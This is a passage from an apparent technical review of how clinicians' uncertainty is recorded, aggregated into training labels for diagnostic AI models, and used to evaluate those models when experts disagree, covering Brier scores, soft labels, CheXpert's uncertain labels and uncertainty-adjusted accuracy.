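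| Short confidence scale | How sure the clinician is of the chosen diagnosis | One click | Omits the alternatives; people use the same points differently |
| Verbal phrase | Doubt about each finding | None, if the report already exists | The same phrase stands for different probabilities |
| Ranked differential diagnosis | The alternatives and their order | One entry per diagnosis | A 51–49 split looks the same as 95–5 |
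| Probability for each diagnosis | The alternatives and how likely each one is | Several entries per case | Rounding; numbers more precise than the belief behind them |

The simplest scale has two points and adds almost no time. In *GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), 13 specialists and trainees marked tumours on whole-body scans. They accepted each lesion by pressing one of two keys, "certain" if they were confident it was a tumour and "uncertain" if something else might explain it but they could not exclude cancer. They had to press a key anyway, and the median time per lesion was 0.81 seconds. Wu and colleagues argue that the "uncertain" labels are not noise, because nobody can classify some small lymph nodes without a follow-up scan. But the "uncertain" label does not distinguish a 10% chance of cancer from a 60% chance.

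Asking people for probabilities takes much longer than asking for a single label. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 crowdworkers, not clinicians, to label small pictures of everyday things such as trucks and frogs. Each annotator gave the most probable label and its probability, could add a second label and probability, and ticked any labels that were definitely wrong. The researchers then turned these answers into soft labels. Annotators took a median of 32 seconds per picture, compared with about 1.8 seconds in an earlier project that asked for only one label.

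The earlier project needed about 51 people per picture to build a soft label from votes, whereas Collins and colleagues used about six. Their method took about twice as much time in total, because six people at 32 seconds each spend 192 seconds on a picture, while 51 people at 1.8 seconds each spend about 92. It could still be useful in medicine, since a hospital may be able to find six dermatologists but not 51. However, dermatologists may not take the same 32 seconds.

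The form also leaves part of the probability unassigned. Suppose a dermatologist choosing among 26 skin conditions enters 80% for naevus and 15% for a harmless keratosis. If the software spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other 24 conditions, melanoma gets about 0.2%, even if she meant the whole 5% for melanoma. A direct question about the most dangerous diagnosis would prevent this. Collins and colleagues estimate that each entry takes 6.4 seconds, so the question would add little time to a ranked differential.

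Even when clinicians use numbers to say how sure they are, they differ in how much confidence they report. In the study of facial lesions, readers with less than a year's experience of dermoscopy felt confident about 28% of their assessments, compared with 64.5% for readers with more than eight years' experience. But the two groups were right almost equally often when choosing among six diagnoses, at 47.7% and 49.1% of the time. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports that men rated their confidence higher than women did.

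Many people also avoid the ends of a scale or use only round numbers. An annotator who answers in multiples of 10% has to report a 4% chance of melanoma as either 0% or 10%, and 10% is above the 5% threshold for excision in the earlier example.

### The Brier score

If annotators know their probabilities will be scored, the scoring rule should not reward exaggeration. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a suitable rule for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. Lower scores are better.

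Suppose a dermatologist believes that a lesion has a 0.7 chance of being melanoma. If she reports 0.7, her penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it is melanoma and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't. Her expected penalty is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she claims to be certain and reports 1, she pays nothing when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, so she expects to pay 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The same holds for any belief *q* and any report *r*, because

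*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

She can't change the first term on the right, which comes from her own doubt about the case. The second term is zero only if she reports what she believes. The penalty has to be squared because she would do better to exaggerate if it were just the absolute difference between report and outcome. If she believed the probability was 0.7, her average penalty would then be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

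The score improves with resolution as well as calibration. If 20% of the lesions in a clinic are malignant, a dermatologist who reports 0.2 for every one is calibrated and scores 0.16. A calibrated colleague who reports 0.8 for a fifth of the lesions and 0.05 for the rest gets a better score, 0.07.

The incentive to report honestly is weakest for small probabilities, which matter most when the disease is dangerous. An annotator who believes the chance of melanoma is 0.06 but reports zero adds only 0.0036 to her expected penalty, yet her label omits a risk high enough to justify an excision.

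The developer also needs to know the true outcome. If the developer uses a panel's majority vote instead, the annotator scores best by predicting how the panel will vote rather than reporting how likely the disease is.

### Correcting one clinician's reports

Developers can also correct a clinician's stated probabilities without changing how the clinician estimates them. They collect past cases in which the clinician stated a probability and the outcome is now known, group the cases by stated probability, and count how often the disease was present in each group. If a dermatologist said "80%" for 200 lesions and histology found cancer in 120, the developer can read her next "80%" as 60%.

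With 200 lesions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 53% to 67%. If she had said "80%" only ten times and six of the lesions were malignant, it would run from about 31% to 83%, too wide for a useful correction. A common remedy is to fit one smooth curve through all her reports, which needs fewer cases but assumes her errors follow a regular pattern. That assumption may not hold, since the Boston radiologists erred in opposite directions for different diseases.

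Wang and colleagues developed a calibration method for phrases that express certainty. They calculated how replacing one phrase with another would change the overall calibration error, then chose replacements that reduced it. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), this meant radiologists should replace many uses of "present" and "likely" with "may". The changes improved calibration on reports set aside for testing, but this assumes that radiologists follow the advice exactly, and nobody has tried it in a clinic. The method can also discard information, because readers can no longer tell cases that would have been described as "likely" from those that would already have been described as "may".

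Recalibration cannot add resolution, which is how well confidence ratings separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. The physicians in the endocrinology study solved 54% of their cases and had the same median confidence whether they were right or wrong. If all their ratings had been 8, recalibration would turn every 8 into 54%, which would match their average accuracy but wouldn't help anyone find the errors.

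Recalibration often fails when the disease is rare. Suppose a dermatologist says "1%" for lesions that look harmless. Even if she follows 100 of them and none is cancer, the true risk could be as high as 3%. She would need about 300 lesions with no cancers to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no more than 1%. Few annotators have that many followed-up cases for one disease at one level of confidence.

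Often nobody learns the outcome. Histology results exist mainly for lesions that looked suspicious enough to remove. A dermatologist might give each of 1,000 lesions a 5% chance of cancer, send the 100 that worry her most for biopsy, and learn that 10 are malignant. Her estimate would then look too low, because 10% of the biopsied lesions were cancer. If the other 900 contain 20 cancers, the true rate is 3% and her estimate was too high. But those 20 may be found years later at another hospital, or never.

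Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether feedback helps clinicians judge themselves better. They randomly assigned 69 trainee general practitioners to see the correct diagnosis after each of 12 written cases or to continue without it. Seeing the answers did not improve calibration overall. On the cases they diagnosed correctly, trainees who saw the answers were even more underconfident than the others, perhaps because their earlier mistakes had made them cautious about everything. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that doctors need feedback on their reasoning as well as the final answer. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* cites an older review in which warnings, rewards and clear instructions all did little to reduce overconfidence.

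### Reasons to hide doubt

All these methods assume that clinicians will write down their doubts, but they can have good reasons not to. *Bold and Wrong* points out that confidence reassures worried patients, and it may also make them more willing to follow the treatment. Recording a "30% chance of melanoma" beside a decision not to operate could also help a patient's lawyer if cancer appears later. The dermatologist lowers her Brier score by 0.09 when she reports 0.7 instead of 1, which is a weak incentive compared with the risk of a lawsuit.

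But fear of a lawsuit can also make doctors overstate their doubt. A pathologist who writes "cannot exclude melanoma" on every ambiguous slide will rarely face blame for missing a melanoma. Liability may therefore lead doctors to state too much doubt or too little, and none of the studies above measured its effect.

The limited evidence suggests that concealing doubt can't be the main cause of overconfidence. Kuhn and colleagues' trainees were overconfident on average even though they were diagnosing fictional patients and had nothing at stake. A habit of sounding sure might persist outside the clinic, but it evidently doesn't stop radiologists from writing "likely" and "may represent" in reports on real patients. Professional norms also vary, and *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* treats awareness of one's own uncertainty as part of a rational approach to difficult pigmented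 lesions.

The objection is weaker for annotators than for doctors treating patients, because annotators can label anonymous images for a developer without adding anything to a patient's record. But recalibration brings back some of the risk, because it requires a file showing how often each clinician was sure but wrong. The developer can replace names in the file with code numbers, but clinicians who suspect that an employer or a court could see it have a reason to answer less candidly from the start.

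## What does a model learn from uncertain labels?

A model trained on clinicians' labels learns their standards, including habits that their colleagues don't share. If several people label each case, the developer has to combine their answers into one training target. How the developer combines them determines whether the model learns that a case was doubtful. Some methods can remove individual slips, but none can correct a mistake that all the annotators make.

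### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, trained eleven models, each on the labels that one intensive-care consultant at a Glasgow hospital gave to the same 60 cases. Each case was an hourly snapshot of a patient, with the heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation. The consultants graded how ill each patient was, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability).

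The researchers then ran all eleven models on 2,600 snapshots from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Kappa between two models' grades averaged 0.255, with pairs ranging from −0.01 to 0.48. Kappa for all eleven together was 0.236, compared with 0.383 on the Glasgow cases.

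Some of these differences came from consultants consistently applying different standards. Consultant C2 gave grade E to 10% of the Glasgow cases and the middle grade, C, to 3.3%, while C8 gave E to 1.7% and C to 36.7%. Their models differed in the same way in Bern, where C2's model gave grade E to 11.2% of the snapshots and C8's to 1.5%.

The models' predictions agreed less for patients who were later discharged (κ = 0.174) than for those who died (κ = 0.267). Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that consultants agree more about who is dying than about who can be discharged. They found the same pattern when they gave the models five hours of readings per patient, and the gap widened with looser cut-offs (κ = 0.294 for discharged patients and 0.579 for those who died).

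They also examined two common ways of settling disagreements between annotators. One is to defer to a "super expert", usually the most senior person. The data were anonymous, so the researchers could not tell who was senior. Instead, they measured how "learnable" each consultant's labels were by training a model on four-fifths of them and checking how well it predicted the rest. They reasoned that if some consultants were better than others, the most learnable labels should also produce the best models in Bern. The correlation was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the idea of a super expert.

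The other way to combine the consultants' labels is by majority vote. A model trained on the majority label of all eleven consultants classified 25.4% of patients in Bern correctly. When only consultants with learnability scores above 0.7 had a vote, the model classified 43.8% correctly.

### How much can 60 cases show?

The finding that different annotators produce different models is the most secure, because it comes from comparing the models' grades directly and does not depend on patient outcomes. But the kappa of 0.255 probably exaggerates the lasting differences between the consultants. C8 gave grade E to one of the 60 cases (1.7%), so C8's model had a single example of the most severe grade, and changing one label could alter such a model considerably. Researchers could test how much of the disagreement comes from small training sets by having one consultant label two different sets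 of 60 cases and comparing the resulting models.

The accuracy results are weaker because they depend on how the researchers matched grades to outcomes. They accepted only A as correct for a patient who left alive and only E for one who died. However, the consultants had graded how ill each patient was and had not been asked to predict the next hour. A patient can be stable long before leaving, and many patients graded E on arrival survive. Any prediction of B, C or D counted as an error, which is why even the better score, 0.438, is below the 0.5 expected from choosing between A and E at random. The selective vote may have scored higher partly because its model predicted the extreme grades more often. Its advantage was only slight with the looser cut-offs.

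The evidence against a super expert is weaker still. With eleven consultants, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.85, and the correlation changed to −0.51 under the looser cut-offs. Learnability is also a poor measure of expertise. A consultant who gave every patient an A would have perfectly learnable labels, while one who weighed several signs might look inconsistent. A low learnability score is a good reason to recheck a consultant's labels, but not to discard them. Nobody can check the Glasgow labels against what happened to the 60 patients, because the anonymous records can't be traced.

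### Majority vote and adjudication

Majority vote gives every annotator equal weight and keeps only the most common answer. It works well at removing independent errors. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90). If they all make errors on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

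Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority vote with adjudication for grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed each one they disagreed about until they reached a consensus. They agreed on moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. A majority vote of their first grades would have missed 25 of these, recording no retinopathy at all in 22.

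Three general ophthalmologists, grading by majority vote, missed 34 of the 210 cases. One specialist reviewed all 193 photographs where their majority grade differed from the consensus, and attributed 69 of the differences to overlooked microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 39 were disputes over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Much of this disagreement was annotation uncertainty, which a second look can reduce.

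Krause and colleagues trained the model on 1.6 million images with their ordinary grades. They used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose the model's settings and 1,813 to test it. They left adjudicating the training images to future work, so the study is not evidence that training on adjudicated labels produces a better model.

Better labels did help the researchers see which settings worked. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. When they scored models against the specialists' majority vote, higher image resolution improved the detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1%. When they scored against the adjudicated consensus, the same change raised AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. A microaneurysm can be smaller than one pixel at low resolution, and the majority vote had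 often missed early disease, so a model that found it would have been marked wrong. The final model also had more training data and a newer design than its predecessor, so its better results can't be attributed to the adjudicated labels alone.

If annotators discuss only the cases they disagree on, adjudication misses any mistake they all made. Krause and colleagues adjudicated this way, and newer studies still do. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, a senior specialist reviewed only the cases on which two optometrists disagreed. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a single ophthalmologist set the reference standard, so there were no disagreements to discuss.

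Even annotators who agree perfectly are applying a particular rule, and a model trained on their labels learns that rule. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) shows this with 310 retinal photographs and three published rules for referring patients, from England, Italy and the International Council of Ophthalmology. The researchers used existing annotations to work out whether each patient would be referred under each rule, then trained one model per rule. The model trained on the English rule matched the English labels on 92.3% of photographs, but matched the labels from the other two rules on only 79.7% and 81.9%. Where two rules conflicted, models matched the rule they were trained on in 75% to 85% of cases. The Italian and international rules differed on only seven photographs, too few to compare.

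### Estimating each annotator's error rates

Majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error, even when the right answers are unknown. It treats the true diagnosis as a hidden quantity and searches for the diagnoses and error rates that best explain all the labels.

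The calculation starts from the votes. If two of three dermatologists call a lesion malignant, its provisional probability of malignancy is 0.67. The software uses these provisional probabilities to estimate how often each dermatologist says "malignant" when a lesion is malignant and when it is benign. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability for every lesion, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

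Suppose the software has estimated that 20% of lesions are malignant and that dermatologist A recognises 95% of malignant lesions and 95% of benign ones. B and C recognise 60% of malignant lesions and 70% of benign ones. A calls a new lesion malignant, while B and C call it benign. If the lesion is malignant, A was right and the other two were wrong. If it is benign, the reverse is true. The two possibilities have these weights:

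malignant: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0304

benign: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196

The probability of malignancy is 0.0304 / (0.0304 + 0.0196) ≈ 0.61. Majority vote would have stored "benign", but this method gives A's label more weight than B's and C's combined.

The multiplication is valid only if the dermatologists' errors are independent once the true diagnosis is fixed. If B and C trained together and both mistake the same kind of melanoma for a mole, the software counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence. It may then rate A as the unreliable one. The basic method also assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on easy and hard cases, and it needs a lot of data. With five grades, as in Glasgow, it would have to estimate 20 error rates for each consultant from only 60 labels.

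STAPLE, a related method for outlines, estimates how well each annotator performs and weights their drawings accordingly. *Data annotation and its evaluation in artificial intelligence-based anatomy recognition* describes STAPLE as standard practice in radiation oncology, but finds no consensus on how to combine annotations of ultrasound images for nerve blocks. *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* compared several ways of turning many people's answers into probabilities, using non-medical text and images. No method was consistently best, but a simple average of the methods' results matched or nearly matched the best method on every task.

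### Why a soft label teaches 0.3

A soft label can be the output of such a calculation, or simply the share of annotators who chose each answer. To see what a model learns from it, we need the formula that training tries to minimise. Most diagnostic classifiers use cross-entropy loss, a penalty for predictions that differ from the label. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with label *p* and predicted probability *q*, it is

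*L*(*q*) = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is

d*L*/d*q* = (*q* − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

Because the denominator is always positive, the slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest at exactly *q* = *p*. If three of ten dermatologists call a lesion malignant, the soft label is 0.3. Predicting 0.3 then gives a loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for predicting 0.1 and 0.69 for predicting 0.5. With a majority-vote label, *p* = 0 and the loss is −log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0, a prediction that the lesion is certainly benign.

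*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states the same result for any number of diagnoses. The result describes the goal of training, which a real model may not reach on new images.

Hard labels can also teach a model how uncertain dermatologists are, provided each label records one dermatologist's judgement and not a majority vote. Suppose 1,000 similar lesions each go to one dermatologist chosen at random, and 300 are labelled "malignant". If the model can't tell the lesions apart, its loss over the whole group is smallest when it predicts a 0.3 probability of malignancy for each. But if ten dermatologists see each lesion and the developer keeps only the majority label, nearly all 1,000 labels will be "benign". This removes most of the uncertainty from the labels, despite using ten times as many readings.

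In an experiment reported in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models trained on soft labels had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for models trained on the majority vote. Models trained on hard labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers also had an error of 0.019. When there were few annotators per case, these models matched the spread of answers better than the models trained on soft labels did.

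Majority labels can also undermine later attempts to correct a model's confidence. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70–30 on one group of cases, and trained a model on the majority labels. They then applied temperature scaling, a common correction that uses a single factor to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Calibration error rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against answers drawn from the full range of annotators. A developer who had kept only the majority labels would have missed this, because the error measured against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%.

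Fitting the correction to all the annotators' answers reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling, across four collections of images and text. Two of these contained skin lesions, but Tao and colleagues simulated the dermatologists' disagreements. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found similar overconfidence using real people's answers to non-medical questions.

The number of annotators a developer needs depends on what the soft labels are for. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), a few per case are enough for a model to match the spread of human answers fairly well, but ranking cases from most to least doubtful takes many more. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to send the most doubtful cases to a specialist. Three votes on a yes-or-no question can only give shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.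 Asking annotators about their own doubts adds some detail, so *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) builds soft labels from "yes", "no" and "unsure" answers by three to ten people per image.

There is less evidence from real clinicians. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,015 images of prostate tissue annotated by an international team of 54 pathologists. Three pathologists marked the tissue patterns in each image, and for every pixel the researchers recorded either the majority label or the split between the three (a soft label). They report that the soft-label model's predictions often reflected how far the pathologists agreed. Their main comparison, with Dice scores of 0.713 and 0.691, doesn't test the effect of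 soft labels. It tests whether it helps to predict named tissue features first and derive the cancer grade from them.

### When the report says "may represent"

Many training sets have only the report that one doctor wrote at the time, not labels from a panel of annotators. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford and wrote software to extract labels from the radiologists' reports. The software labelled a phrase such as "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" as "uncertain". For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), the training set had about as many uncertain labels (29,377) as positive ones (29,333). For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, it had almost twice as many uncertain labels as positive ones.

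Irvin and colleagues trained models using five ways of handling the uncertain labels, then compared the models' AUCs on 200 X-ray examinations that three radiologists had relabelled.

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Missing (left out of the loss) | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
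| Replaced by a first model's prediction | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| A third class of its own | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

Treating "uncertain" as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues attribute this to the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which is common in radiologists' reports and which the software marked as uncertain for both conditions. When the three radiologists looked at such images, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. For an enlarged heart, many of the uncertain labels were borderline cases, so leaving them out removed the most useful training examples.

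The differences are less certain than they appear in the table. With 200 examinations, the best way of handling uncertain labels was significantly better than the worst only for atelectasis and an enlarged heart. The radiologists could also answer "uncertain likely" or "uncertain unlikely", but the researchers converted these answers to "present" and "absent" before taking the majority vote.

AUC also doesn't reflect the largest effect of choosing how to count uncertain labels. Counting them as positive rather than negative raises the share of X-rays labelled with atelectasis in the training set from 15.6% to 31.3%. Cross-entropy pulls predictions towards the labels, so the average predicted probability should roughly double too. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the X-rays, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. But a doctor who investigates any finding above 20% would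 investigate many more patients when using the model trained with uncertain labels as positive.

Researchers now more often treat these choices as separate questions. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) evaluates models on one test set under two definitions of a positive case and analyses them as different targets. Atelectasis has 144 positive cases if "uncertain" counts as positive and 88 if it doesn't. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) adds a compromise, randomly labelling half of the uncertain cases positive and the other half negative. By the argument about cross-entropy, this teaches a model to predict 0.5 for X-rays with hedged reports, whether the radiologist wrote "probably" or "cannot exclude".

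A better option is to give each hedging phrase its own probability. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) ranks common phrases, has experts check the order, and uses the ranking to assign each finding a probability. But the Boston radiologists' reports showed that a phrase can mean different probabilities for different diseases. Having radiologists label reports by hand doesn't remove the problem either. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that more cautious radiologists may choose "uncertain" where the evidence suggests that a finding is probably present.

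### Expert opinion or disease?

Soft labels and discussion suit different kinds of doubt. Suppose three of ten readers spot a microaneurysm and the other seven overlook it. A soft label of 0.3 records the oversight as doubt about the patient, whereas a discussion would probably change the label to 1. If the photograph is too blurred to decide, the soft label is better, because a unanimous grade reached through discussion would imply more certainty than the image can justify. A developer could combine the two methods by letting annotators discuss a case and then recording any remaining disagreement. Tao and colleagues treat disagreement as inherent to the task, which doesn't fit the retinopathy study, where many disagreements came from missed lesions.

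None of this helps when annotators share an error. Suppose one in ten dermatologists calls a certain kind of lesion malignant, but tissue would show cancer in one in four such lesions. A model trained on soft labels learns to predict 0.1, and adding more dermatologists would only bring the labels closer to 0.1. Dawid and Skene's method could do worse, because it may score the dissenting tenth as poor annotators and push the probability towards zero. Very experienced clinicians do make the same mistakes, as the six dermatologists who mistook melanomas for moles did.

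A model trained on soft labels predicts how likely clinicians like its annotators are to give a diagnosis. That can differ from the probability that the patient has the disease, and better calibration doesn't necessarily bring the two closer. Tao and colleagues measure "true-label" calibration against an answer drawn at random from the annotators, so a model could score perfectly and still miss every cancer that dermatologists miss. The same applies to accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models* reviews 41 studies of retinopathy grading in which expert reading was the reference standard, so their results measure how well the models agree with expert readers.

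A prediction of expert opinion can still be useful. For the many skin conditions without tissue results, expert opinion is the best label available, and a patient who would wait months for a dermatologist may benefit from a good estimate of what one would say. But a doctor who reads an output of 0.1 as a 10% chance of cancer, and decides against a biopsy on that basis, is relying on an estimate the model was never trained to make.

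A developer who wants a model to predict disease needs labels that don't depend on the same people looking at the same image. In Krause and colleagues' study, specialists graded macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, from fatty deposits in flat photographs. Diagnosing it properly generally requires stereoscopic images or a scan that shows the retina in depth, and the researchers recommend adding such scans to the reference standard. *Objective Assessment of Ideomotor Limb Apraxia Using Markerless Computer Vision* proposes assessing a movement disorder with a model trained on the full spread of raters' scores and checked against independent evidence, such as how well patients use tools in daily life.

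Outcomes can involve human judgement too. In the Bern data, death was a fact about the patient, but discharge was a decision by the hospital's doctors. A model that predicts discharge perfectly has learned when doctors in Bern discharge patients from intensive care, and doctors in Glasgow may do so earlier or later.

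## How can a system be tested when experts disagree on the answer?

Developers usually test a diagnostic system by recording one answer per case and counting how often the system matches it. When experts disagree, this can make a system look more accurate than it is, or rank the worse of two systems higher. Developers can avoid much of the problem by keeping every expert's answer and scoring the system against all of them. But that score still measures agreement with experts. To find out whether a system detects disease, developers need results from biopsies or follow-up, which exist for only some patients.

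### What one answer per case does to a score

Adding dermatologists to a panel but keeping only their majority vote can inflate a system's score. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of rashes, each from a different patient. Sixty have a clear diagnosis. The other forty could be eczema or psoriasis, and for each of them 60% of dermatologists would say eczema. Suppose also that 60% of those forty patients, or 24, really have eczema. A system that gets the clear cases right and answers "eczema" for the rest is right about 84 patients. With panels of three, some of the forty would be labelled psoriasis by chance, and the system would score about 86%. With a large panel, the majority label would be "eczema" for all forty, and the system would score 100%.

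A single answer can also change which system comes first. Many studies compare systems by AUC, which depends only on how a system ranks diseased cases against healthy ones. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, recommend a soft version that uses the share of annotators who call each case positive, *p*. It adds up *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢ) for every pair in which the system ranks case *j* above case *i*:

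soft AUC = Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*n*⁺*n*⁻)

Here *n*⁺ is the sum of *p* over all cases and *n*⁻ is the sum of 1 − *p*. If every *p* is 0 or 1, the formula gives the ordinary AUC.

Suppose ten dermatologists vote on four lesions, and 10, 6, 4 and 0 of them say "malignant". Majority vote labels the first two malignant and the others benign. Two systems rank the lesions differently:

| System | Malignant votes for each lesion, in the system's order | Ordinary AUC | Soft AUC |
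|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 10, 4, 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Y | 10, 4, 6, 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

System X ranks a disputed lesion above one that all ten dermatologists call malignant. This doesn't affect ordinary AUC, because both lesions have the same label. System Y swaps two lesions that the dermatologists could barely separate, and ordinary AUC penalizes this heavily. Even the perfect order would have a soft AUC of only 0.84, so a soft AUC below the ordinary AUC doesn't mean that a system has become worse.

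Lionetti and colleagues compared classifiers built on four standard image networks, using nine tasks from one collection of skin images and two of chest X-rays. Soft scores were lower and closer together than ordinary scores, and the leading network often changed. On one of the X-ray collections, VGG-16, the oldest network, came first for all three findings. For pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), the ordinary AUC explained less than half of the variation in the soft AUC (*R*² = 0.465).

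That figure rests on only four networks, and the skin labels came from students who had rated features such as asymmetry, not from clinicians making diagnoses. A more useful result is that soft rankings were more stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the annotations across 13 tasks. A developer who picks a system by its soft score is therefore less likely to be swayed by who happened to annotate the test set. Nobody has yet shown that choosing systems this way improves outcomes for patients.

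### Scoring against many possible answers

A vote share is an estimate from a few people, and another six dermatologists might have voted differently. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) allow for this by scoring a system against many possible sets of probabilities instead of a single answer. The revised title of their paper on Google's skin data is *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*.

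The researchers start from the annotations, written *b*. Each annotation is one dermatologist's differential diagnosis, a ranking of possible conditions that allows ties. The dermatologists had also entered confidence values, but these weren't comparable between people, so the researchers kept only the order of the conditions.

Google's earlier method, inverse rank normalisation, turns the experts' ranked lists of diagnoses into one set of probabilities. A diagnosis gets 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The developers add up each diagnosis's points and divide by the total for all diagnoses. They then treat the diagnosis with the most points as the correct answer.

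Stutz and colleagues call a set of probabilities over the diagnoses "plausibilities" and write it λ (lambda). One λ might give haemangioma (a usually harmless growth of blood vessels) 0.6 and melanoma 0.4. They use a statistical model to draw 1,000 λs for each case, all compatible with the dermatologists' lists. A λ split almost evenly between two diagnoses indicates inherent uncertainty about the photograph. Annotation uncertainty appears as differences among the sampled λs.

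The size of those differences depends on reliability, a number the user chooses to express how much to trust the annotators. In the simpler of the two models, PrIRN, the samples come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Its parameters are the inverse-rank probabilities multiplied by the reliability, γ. Suppose the inverse-rank probabilities are 0.6 for haemangioma and 0.4 for melanoma. With γ = 10, the samples vary widely, and haemangioma has the higher probability in about 75% of them. With γ = 100, they cluster around 0.6 and 0.4, and haemangioma has the higher probability in about 98%.

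The other model, Plackett–Luce, treats each dermatologist's list as a series of draws without replacement, in which more plausible diagnoses tend to be drawn earlier. It then uses the lists to estimate the plausibilities that could have produced them.

With *M* samples, the certainty of a diagnosis *y* is the share of samples in which *y* comes first:

Certainty(*y*) = *P*(*y* = argmaxⱼ λⱼ) ≈ (samples in which *y* has the highest plausibility) / *M*

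The "argmax" is the diagnosis with the highest plausibility. **Annotation certainty** is the largest of these values for a case, so it would be 0.75 or 0.98 in the example. **Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy** replaces the usual yes-or-no mark for each case with the share of samples whose leading diagnosis is among the system's top *k* diagnoses, *C*:

UA-accuracy = average over all cases of *P*(argmaxⱼ λⱼ ∈ *C*)

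A system that answers only "haemangioma" scores 0.75 on the example case when γ = 10. No other single answer could score higher, so a low average score may reflect uncertain labels rather than a weak system. Developers should report annotation certainty alongside accuracy.

Both measures can miss inherent uncertainty. If a thousand trusted dermatologists split 60–40 between haemangioma and melanoma, every sample would lie close to 0.6 and 0.4. Haemangioma would rank first in every sample, so annotation certainty would be 1, even though 400 dermatologists chose melanoma. Stutz and colleagues therefore also calculate set accuracy by checking whether the system's top two or three diagnoses match the top two or three in each sample.

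### Haemangioma or melanoma?

One lesion shows how much this can change a test result. Six dermatologists looked at photographs of it. Two ranked haemangioma alone in first place, a third ranked it tied for first, and a fourth ranked it second. Five listed melanoma, one as the only diagnosis, one tied for first and three lower down. The sixth listed neither.

If tied diagnoses each get the full points for their place, inverse rank normalisation gives haemangioma 3.5 points and melanoma 3.33, so the stored answer is "haemangioma". Two dermatologists put haemangioma alone in first place and melanoma in a three-way tie for second. If one of them had been absent, melanoma would have won by 2.83 to 2.5. Splitting the points between tied diagnoses changes the totals but not the winner, with or without that dermatologist.

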